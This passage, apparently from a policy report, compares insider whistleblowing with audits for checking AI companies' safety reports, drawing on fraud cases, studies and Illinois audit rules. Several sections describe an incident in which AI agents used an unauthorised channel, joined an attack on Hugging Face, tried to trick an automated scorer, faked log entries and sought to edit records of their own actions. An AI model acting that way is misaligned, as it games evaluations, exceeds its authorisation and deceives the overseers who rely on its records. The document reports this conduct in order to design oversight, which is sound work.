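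A defendant can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government must show that the defendant acted "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A false statement is material if it could influence a decision to pay. The government argued that Georgia Tech's score was material because the Defense Department could not award the contracts without one.

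| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Georgia Tech files the score of 98 |
| November 2021 | Koza notices the missing software |
| July 2022 | Craig and Koza sue under seal |
| October 2022 | DARPA signs a new contract for work at the same lab |
| February 2024 | The Justice Department joins the case |
| August 2024 | The department files its own complaint |
| May 2025 | The parties tell the court they have a tentative settlement |
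| September 2025 | They sign the final agreement |

The case settled more than three years after the lawsuit began and nearly five years after the score was filed. The Justice Department said DARPA took the score into account when it signed the October 2022 contract, three months after the insiders sued. By April 2024 the government had paid in full $9.3 million in invoices under that contract. DARPA did not formally demand that the university fix the alleged violations until August 2024.

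The public documents do not show whether DARPA's contracting staff knew about the sealed lawsuit. If they didn't, one part of the government was investigating a score while another used it to award a contract. California could repeat this mistake if the Attorney General receives a tip about a summary and the Office of Emergency Services continues to accept that summary as accurate.

### A small settlement

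The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* required Georgia Tech's contracting arm to pay $875,000, half of it as restitution. The government paid Craig and Koza $201,250 of that, or 23%. If they split it equally, each received about $100,600 before tax, more than three years after suing. The agreement left their legal fees to a separate deal.

The settlement was about 4.5% of the roughly $19.5 million the government had paid on the disputed invoices. If a court had treated that whole amount as a loss, triple damages would have exceeded $58 million.

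Georgia Tech denied the allegations throughout. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) explains that the university generally argued that its contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the security rules. If a court had agreed, much of the case could have failed, even though nobody disputed that the lab had worked for years without antivirus software. The Justice Department did not explain how the parties reached the settlement amount.

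The government also narrowed the case. Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) notes that the insiders had pointed to "hundreds of contracts", while the department concentrated on one lab. That was probably sensible, because investigators could far more easily prove what one lab had installed than what every lab had, but the public never learned how many other labs had the same problem.

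The settlement also did not require Georgia Tech to improve its security. Caravati's suspension of billing did more to protect the lab's data than the lawsuit did, and it worked in days. Unlike the compliance team, she could stop the money. An AI company's internal reporting channel would be more useful if the person who received a report could similarly delay a launch or a filing until someone had checked the claim.

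### Penn State's promised repair dates

Pennsylvania State University's case involved a different kind of false statement. According to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university disclosed in its scores that some security measures were missing. The government alleged that Penn State misstated when it would put them in place and did not follow through on its plans. The settlement covered 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA.

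Matthew Decker, the former chief information officer of a Penn State research laboratory, sued the university in October 2022. Carlton Fields reports that Decker said he had first taken his concerns to university leaders and that they had suppressed them. *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024) recounts that the case settled two years later, after a long pause to let the Justice Department finish investigating. Decker received $250,000, and Penn State did not admit liability.

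An AI company could make the same kind of statement by telling the state that it will connect a missing monitor by June. An official who reads the summary in April can't tell whether anyone intends to do the work, but an engineer would know if her team had no budget or staff for it.

Crowell & Moring (2024) suggested that the lack of a security breach may have made it harder for the government to show actual damages, which would help explain the size of Penn State's settlement. A false report about AI safety will often raise the same problem, because officials want to discover it before the model harms anyone. SB 53's fines do not depend on a financial loss, and a single maximum fine of $1 million would be larger than Georgia Tech's settlement.

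More cases like these may follow. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who brought both, told Report on Research Compliance in 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen similar cases under seal. The public therefore can't yet count how many insiders at defence contractors have come forward, or how often the government has found their claims too weak to pursue.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's promises to the FTC

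Peiter Zatko's complaint against Twitter had a less certain outcome than Koza's, although Zatko was more senior and had more evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had placed Twitter under a consent order in 2011 after hackers took control of accounts. This settlement required Twitter to maintain a comprehensive security programme, stop misleading users about how it protected their data, and obtain an outside assessment every two years for a decade.

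Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. The company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a disclosure of about 200 pages, including exhibits, to the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department, and The Washington Post and CNN published it in August. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and had misled regulators about whether it deleted the data of users who closed their accounts. In support, he claimed that about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software and that around half of its employees could reach sensitive systems.

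Twitter said it had dismissed Peiter Zatko, its former security chief, for poor performance, and called his disclosure inaccurate. He testified before the Senate in September 2022. The FTC looked into Twitter's compliance, but by the end of 2024 it had announced no penalty based on his claims. Elon Musk bought the company three months after the disclosure and cut much of its staff, and many of the FTC's later questions were about Musk's actions.

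The lack of a penalty doesn't show that Zatko was wrong. His broadest claim was hard to prove because the order required a security programme that was reasonable for a company of Twitter's size and complexity. Outdated servers are evidence that the programme fell short, but a company can argue that it protected them in other ways. His claim about deleted data was narrower, and investigators could check it by comparing what Twitter had told the FTC with what remained in its databases.

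Twitter had already paid $150 million in May 2022 for breaking the same order. It had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. Twitter had disclosed this itself in 2019, and its admission of a specific practice gave the FTC a much easier starting point than Zatko's description of a whole security programme.

Like Zatko, an insider at a frontier developer would find it hard to prove that the company had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The insider would not have this difficulty if the company had promised to test every model before staff use it.

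### Erika Cheung and the Theranos laboratory

Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed that it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung worked in its California laboratory for about six months and left in April 2014. She had seen the company's own device repeatedly fail quality control, in which staff test a sample with a known value to see whether the device measures it correctly.

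Her colleague Tyler Shultz was troubled by how Theranos handled another check. Outside organisations send samples to laboratories and grade their results, and federal rules require laboratories to test these samples the same way they test patients' samples. Theranos analysed them on ordinary commercial machines while using its own device for some patients' tests. The results it submitted could therefore be accurate and still misrepresent the tests that patients received. In 2014 Shultz used a false name to describe the practice to New York's laboratory regulators, and an official replied that it would break the rules.

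An ordinary inspection had already missed the problem at Theranos. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that an inspector visited in December 2013 but did not see the separate room that held the company's devices. To find the devices, the inspector needed someone to tell them about the room.

Cheung emailed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, about 17 months after leaving Theranos. By then the company's lawyers had threatened to sue her. Inspectors arrived within days, in September 2015. A routine inspection was due around then, so her email may not have been the only reason for the visit, but the inspectors learned from it what to look for.

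In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems in its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company later voided two years of results from its device, and in July the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, but not of defrauding patients.

The regulator issued formal findings about four months after the complaint, while the Georgia Tech case took more than three years to go from lawsuit to settlement. The regulator's inspectors could enter the laboratory, read the quality control records and compare them with established limits. California, by contrast, would have to start with a subpoena even if it received a tip as good as Cheung's.

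### How often employees expose fraud

Famous cases can't show how often insiders succeed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to measure this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, mainly from shareholder lawsuits, after filtering out cases that looked frivolous. They used press reports and other records to identify who first exposed each fraud.

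Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that someone other than the company's management revealed, compared with about 10% for auditors and about 7% for the SEC. Other people still exposed most of the cases, and journalists and industry regulators were important among them.

Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the False Claims Act, because the government pays for a large part of American health care and insiders there can often sue for a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money, but it is consistent with the idea that rewards matter when speaking up can hurt an employee's career. The researchers found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, left under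 pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, addresses this limitation using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined these companies closely. Frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were therefore much more likely to come out.

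Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. Then any difference in the share caught comes from the extra scrutiny. If c is the share of ordinary companies caught and a is the share of former Andersen clients caught, the normal detection rate is at most

c / a

To illustrate with invented figures, if 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients are caught committing fraud, then at most a third of frauds are normally detected. The share could be lower because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may have missed some.

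The researchers' own estimate was also about one third. They calculated that around 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7–14%. The main weakness of their method is that it assumes Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If a lax auditor attracted dishonest companies, more of them would have been caught for that reason alone, and the method would underestimate how much fraud is ordinarily detected. The researchers compared Andersen's clients with other companies before the collapse and found little sign of such a difference.

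If a third of frauds are detected and employees expose 17% of those, the two studies together imply that employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This is close to the 5% used earlier for a company whose staff are afraid, and far below the more hopeful 30%. The comparison is loose, because an employee may send a tip without being the one who exposes the fraud, and a false safety report is not securities fraud. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that most false AI reports would produce a tip.

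### What whistleblowers add to enforcement

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) matched government records of employees' allegations to US enforcement actions over misleading financial statements. Cases that involved a whistleblower ended in larger penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives than cases that didn't. Regulators also began enforcement proceedings sooner in the whistleblower cases.

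Whistleblowers may have caused some of this by supplying better evidence, but they may also be more likely to come forward about serious frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for observable differences, such as the size of the misconduct, but they could not randomly assign whistleblowers to cases. An earlier start also does not guarantee a quick finish, as Georgia Tech's long case shows.

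Financial enforcement figures also leave out the many tips that don't lead to enforcement action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives a fuller account in its yearly reports on the safety allegations it receives. It sorts them by site and by type of source, including employees, contractors and anonymous sources. The allegations cover all kinds of safety problems, so they can't show how often a plant's reports are false. But outsiders can see when one site starts to receive more allegations than the others.

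### Which lessons apply to AI

The Georgia Tech case is the most useful for AI because the score looked precise and officials had no practical way to see what it described. An AI company could make a similar mistake by reporting results for a different model from the one its staff use, or by describing standard safeguards that few teams have adopted. Officials could ask every developer to identify the model version and computer systems behind each claim. An engineer who saw the answer could tell whether it matched the system she worked on.

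Knowledge is similarly divided among staff. An agency that rejected a tip because the sender knew only some of the facts would have rejected Koza's.

The law is much less favourable to AI employees. The False Claims Act applies to claims for government money, so it doesn't cover a safety report to California. It could apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency under a contract that required certain safeguards and then lied about them. Otherwise an AI employee can't start a case herself or claim a share of the penalty.

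Defence contractors and clinical laboratories also have to meet detailed standards that they didn't write. A contractor loses five points for a missing antivirus program, whatever its managers think of the rule. At a frontier developer, an investigator may first have to settle what the company's own framework means, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Georgia Tech could still argue over whether the federal rules applied to its research, but an AI company will usually have more room to argue.

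The defence industry also has some 220,000 contractors, enough for lawyers to specialise in these cases, recognise patterns and tell a client what a case is likely to be worth. Courts have spent decades deciding what counts as a knowing or material falsehood under the False Claims Act. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers only a handful of large developers. The first employees to use it will have few precedents for judging whether their evidence is good enough, so their cases may take longer.

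## How insider reports compare with audits, and how the two can be combined

An audit is a planned examination by an independent party that chooses what to inspect and states how much assurance its findings give. An auditor visiting the developer of R-7 could have asked for the launch and testing dates of every model, without waiting for an engineer to notice the gap. SB 53 does not require audits. Illinois will require them yearly from 2028, but an auditor who spends a few weeks or months at a company sees much less of it than its employees do.

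### Six differences

| | Insider report | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | The employee, based on what she happens to see | The auditor, within limits set by law or contract |
| Coverage | Usually one statement or event | A planned sample of statements, teams or models |
| Timing | At any time, even before the company files | On a schedule, often months after the event |
| Independence | She works for the company and may have a grudge or a loyalty | Works for another organisation, but often depends on the company for fees and access |
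| Access to intent | Often good: she may have heard why a manager deleted a result | Usually poor: records show what happened more clearly than why |
| Meaning of a clean result | Silence usually means little | The auditor found nothing wrong in what it checked, at its stated level of assurance |

An auditor can estimate how often a company's reports are wrong by checking a random sample of its statements. Suppose a company makes 200 checkable statements in a year and an auditor checks 30 of them at random. If three are false, the auditor would estimate that about 10% of the 200 are false, with a wide margin of error. If none are false, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the 200 are false.

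Tips can't be used to estimate how many of a company's statements are false, because employees don't choose which statements to report at random. Ten tips could be about ten separate lies, or they could all come from one unhappy team. A tip with good evidence can prove that a particular report is false, but no number of tips, including zero, can show that the other reports are accurate.

Random checks are much worse than insider reports at finding a single lie. If only one of the 200 statements is false, an auditor who checks 30 has a 15% chance of finding it, whereas an engineer who knows which one it is can simply report it. Like the official who testified about Georgia Tech's score, she may also know why the company made the false statement.

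### Errors that no employee can report

Employees can report a problem only if at least one of them has noticed it, however well the law protects them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

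Staff did see some warning signs. METR's report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an outage on 4 July caused by heavy agent activity. OpenAI paused some tests while it fixed a weakness the agents had exploited, then approved a restart on 7 July. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring had also seen part of the problem. Even an insider who can't report what the agents are doing can sometimes report that nobody is watching them.

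Insiders won't report an error that the whole staff shares. Suppose every evaluator at a company believes its biological-weapons test shows the most a model can do, but the test is too weak. The company will report a low risk, and everyone in a position to contradict the report will agree with it. Outsiders with their own tests might find the hidden ability, but the field is small and they may rely on the same methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, acknowledges that even a multi-year audit with full access could miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry has discovered.

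Work that AI agents do with little supervision may have no human witness. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel the company had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents' records ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but had to use other AI agents to read most of the records.

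If agents take over more of the testing, monitoring and report-writing at AI companies, fewer employees will see the facts behind a compliance report. This is an inference from one incident, and the figures show how much activity can escape human notice, not how much safety work agents now do. If it is right, stronger whistleblower laws won't solve the problem, because they can only protect people who know those facts.

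AI agents cannot yet reliably replace those people. Wijk and colleagues found that an AI agent analysing the attack had described another agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When they asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. At least one agent involved in the tests did call the activity malicious and decline to take part, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A company could let agents send such objections to a human, who would still have to check them.

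### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Auditors can also fail to report what they find, particularly when the company they examine pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had formal safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

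In practice, factories could look for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

The researchers studied 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

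- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system made these false reports 80% less likely. Factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted.

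Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. The old system had therefore led firms to misreport, even though they could report more accurately under different rules.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An engineer can return to a factory and measure the same chimney, but an AI auditor can repeat a company's test only if the company has kept the exact model version and test settings.

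Financial auditing has had similar trouble. In the study of American corporate frauds described earlier, auditors exposed fewer cases than employees did, even though large public companies must have auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would have only a few potential clients.

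### What the Illinois audits will check

A law passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

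The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. An auditor who writes a harsh report will receive this year's fee but may lose next year's contract. The audit provisions don't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks, and they don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The auditor must decide whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and with the ban on false statements. It should therefore be able to find a gap like the one in R-7's testing. It does not have to decide whether the company's models are safe. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. So a company with lax danger thresholds could still receive a clean report.

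The audit may not cover unreported incidents either. The act limits it to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Levi and colleagues read the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, and a clause on equivalent federal laws also mentions audits of incident reporting, so legislators may have intended the broader meaning. If the narrow reading is right, employees will remain the main check on incidents that a company never reports.

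The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, but it may redact both the published version and the copy. If officials ask to see the original, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and security details. An employee who has read the original could tell officials whether the missing passages matter.

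### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues want every auditor to state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know what the audit could have missed. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI companies and could gain business from the proposal, but they state plainly in their table of the levels what audits can't do.

| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
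|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | Careless safety work; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
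| 3: High | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; material false statements | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

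The proposal recommends Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described Level 3 as very difficult and Level 4 as infeasible. The auditors most companies could hire soon would therefore be good at finding honest mistakes but poor at finding fraud, because they would have to assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. An employee may be the only person who can tell them if that assumption is wrong.

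Employees could also prevent what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved model and misses a riskier one. A Level 2 auditor can use statistical signatures to check that the model it tested is the one customers receive. This check won't reveal a different model running on an internal server, but an engineer who works on the server can tell the auditor about that model.

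### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower than an audit, but it shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a company's records in a short time. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

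OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main channel, an assurance few employees could have given from memory.

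The investigation also corrected The Decoder's report that the goal of the attack was to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. At least 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had created, although the ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

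In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes it harder to say whether the attack met SB 53's deception category, because the agents seem to have faked their logs mainly to fool a scoring program.

The investigation had substantial limits. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded earlier activity, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the agreement. The investigators say the company removed nothing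 important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

METR needs companies' cooperation to do this work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and argued for laws forcing companies to accept outside investigations after sufficiently severe incidents.

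Employees might have been able to answer some of the questions the agreement excluded, such as how managers responded to criticism of the safeguards. But METR could reconstruct days of activity that no employee had watched.

### A combined design

A regulator could combine audits and insider reports in five steps:

1. **Audit at random, whether or not anyone has complained.** The regulator assigns each company an auditor and pays from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The auditor takes a random sample of statements from the company's compliance reports and compares each with the underlying records. A second team repeats some of the checks.
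2. **Use tips to redirect the audit.** If an engineer reports the gap in R-7's testing, the regulator asks the auditor to check the launch and testing dates of several models, including R-7.
3. **Interview staff in private.** The auditor chooses whom to interview, keeps managers out of the room and asks everyone on a team the same opening questions.
4. **Preserve the logs.** The company keeps deployment records, test results, monitoring alerts and drafts of its reports for a fixed period, in storage that neither the staff involved nor the company's AI agents can alter.
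5. **Require sworn filings.** A senior executive declares under penalty of perjury that the report is accurate and lists what she did to check it.

The auditor should report the results of random and tip-led checks separately. Suppose it finds one false statement in a random sample of 30, and four more among five statements that employees had flagged. The random sample suggests that about 3% of the company's statements are false. Pooling the two sets would give 14%, but that figure would mostly reflect how well employees pick out false statements. Random checks also help hide the fact that an employee gave a tip, as described earlier.

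The rule on logs has to cover AI agents as well as people. METR's investigators found that agents had looked for ways to edit the records of their own actions. The investigators saw no case of an agent later changing the original records, but couldn't rule one out. If a company has no good reason for refusing to hand over a log, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count the refusal against it. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing access than by cooperating.

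Insider evidence about intent is more valuable when a filing is sworn. Perjury generally requires a person to know that the statement is false, and a deployment log alone can't show what the person knew. The message the R-7 engineer sent on 9 April could show this if the executive who swore to the summary had read it.

Under this system, an auditor could find the R-7 gap even if the engineer never made an accusation. The random sample might include the company's claim that it tested every model before use. If it didn't, an auditor interviewing her team might ask when each model became available to staff. She could answer "6 April" without accusing anyone of lying, and the auditor could compare that date with the test records.

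### Whistleblowers as one layer of several

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, proposes a broader combination for countries that want to check one another's compliance with AI treaties. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of computer use, such as electricity consumption;
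- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by national agencies.

The paper rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but considers their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. The hardware layers could reveal a large undeclared training run even if every employee kept quiet, but still need considerable research. They would also do little to expose many false compliance reports, since a power meter can't show, for example, that a manager deleted a bad test result from a draft.

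Combining several checks helps most if they fail for different reasons. For example, if an audit misses a particular false statement 60% of the time and employees fail to report it 70% of the time, both miss it only 42% of the time, provided the two failures are unrelated. Tips and interviews are likely to fail together, because an employee who is afraid to write to the state may also be afraid to speak openly to an auditor. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could weaken both tips and interviews, but it wouldn't change what a preserved log contains.

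### Cost, security and trust

Audits would be a small expense for the companies covered, though some may object to it. A $1 million Level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. A regulator could start with small random samples and reserve longer audits for the most capable models or for companies with credible tips against them.

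Paying auditors centrally would require a new source of funds. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and legislators could create a similar levy to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues list levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best. Gujarat's experiment is some of the better evidence available, and it supports having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

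Security is a more serious objection, because each outsider who sees model weights or dangerous test results could leak them or become a target for spies. However, auditors can check many compliance statements using dates, settings and drafts, without handling the weights. For more sensitive material, Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on company premises. Companies could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Researchers have tested secure computing systems that let an evaluator examine a model without either side exposing its secrets, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

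These precautions can also obstruct an audit. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 30 statements with thousands of log entries. If the developer alone decides which precautions are necessary, it can slow an unwelcome inquiry without openly refusing access. An independent mediator should therefore settle disputes over precautions quickly.

Managers may also argue that tips and private interviews would lead colleagues to inform on each other. Staff might stop writing down their doubts, or keep bad news from anyone who might repeat it to an auditor. Routine interviews should cause less suspicion than an investigation that follows a tip, because everyone on the team takes part and nobody has to volunteer. If the law required companies to admit auditors, organisations like METR would not need to preserve a company's goodwill to be allowed back.

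Employees are still likely to be somewhat less candid with an auditor whose notes the Attorney General could use against their company. METR's investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but METR's inquiry could not lead directly to a fine. A regulator could encourage candour by promising not to seek penalties for honest mistakes that a company corrects promptly. That promise would matter most for missed incident reports and broken framework commitments, which SB 53's good-faith exception does not cover.
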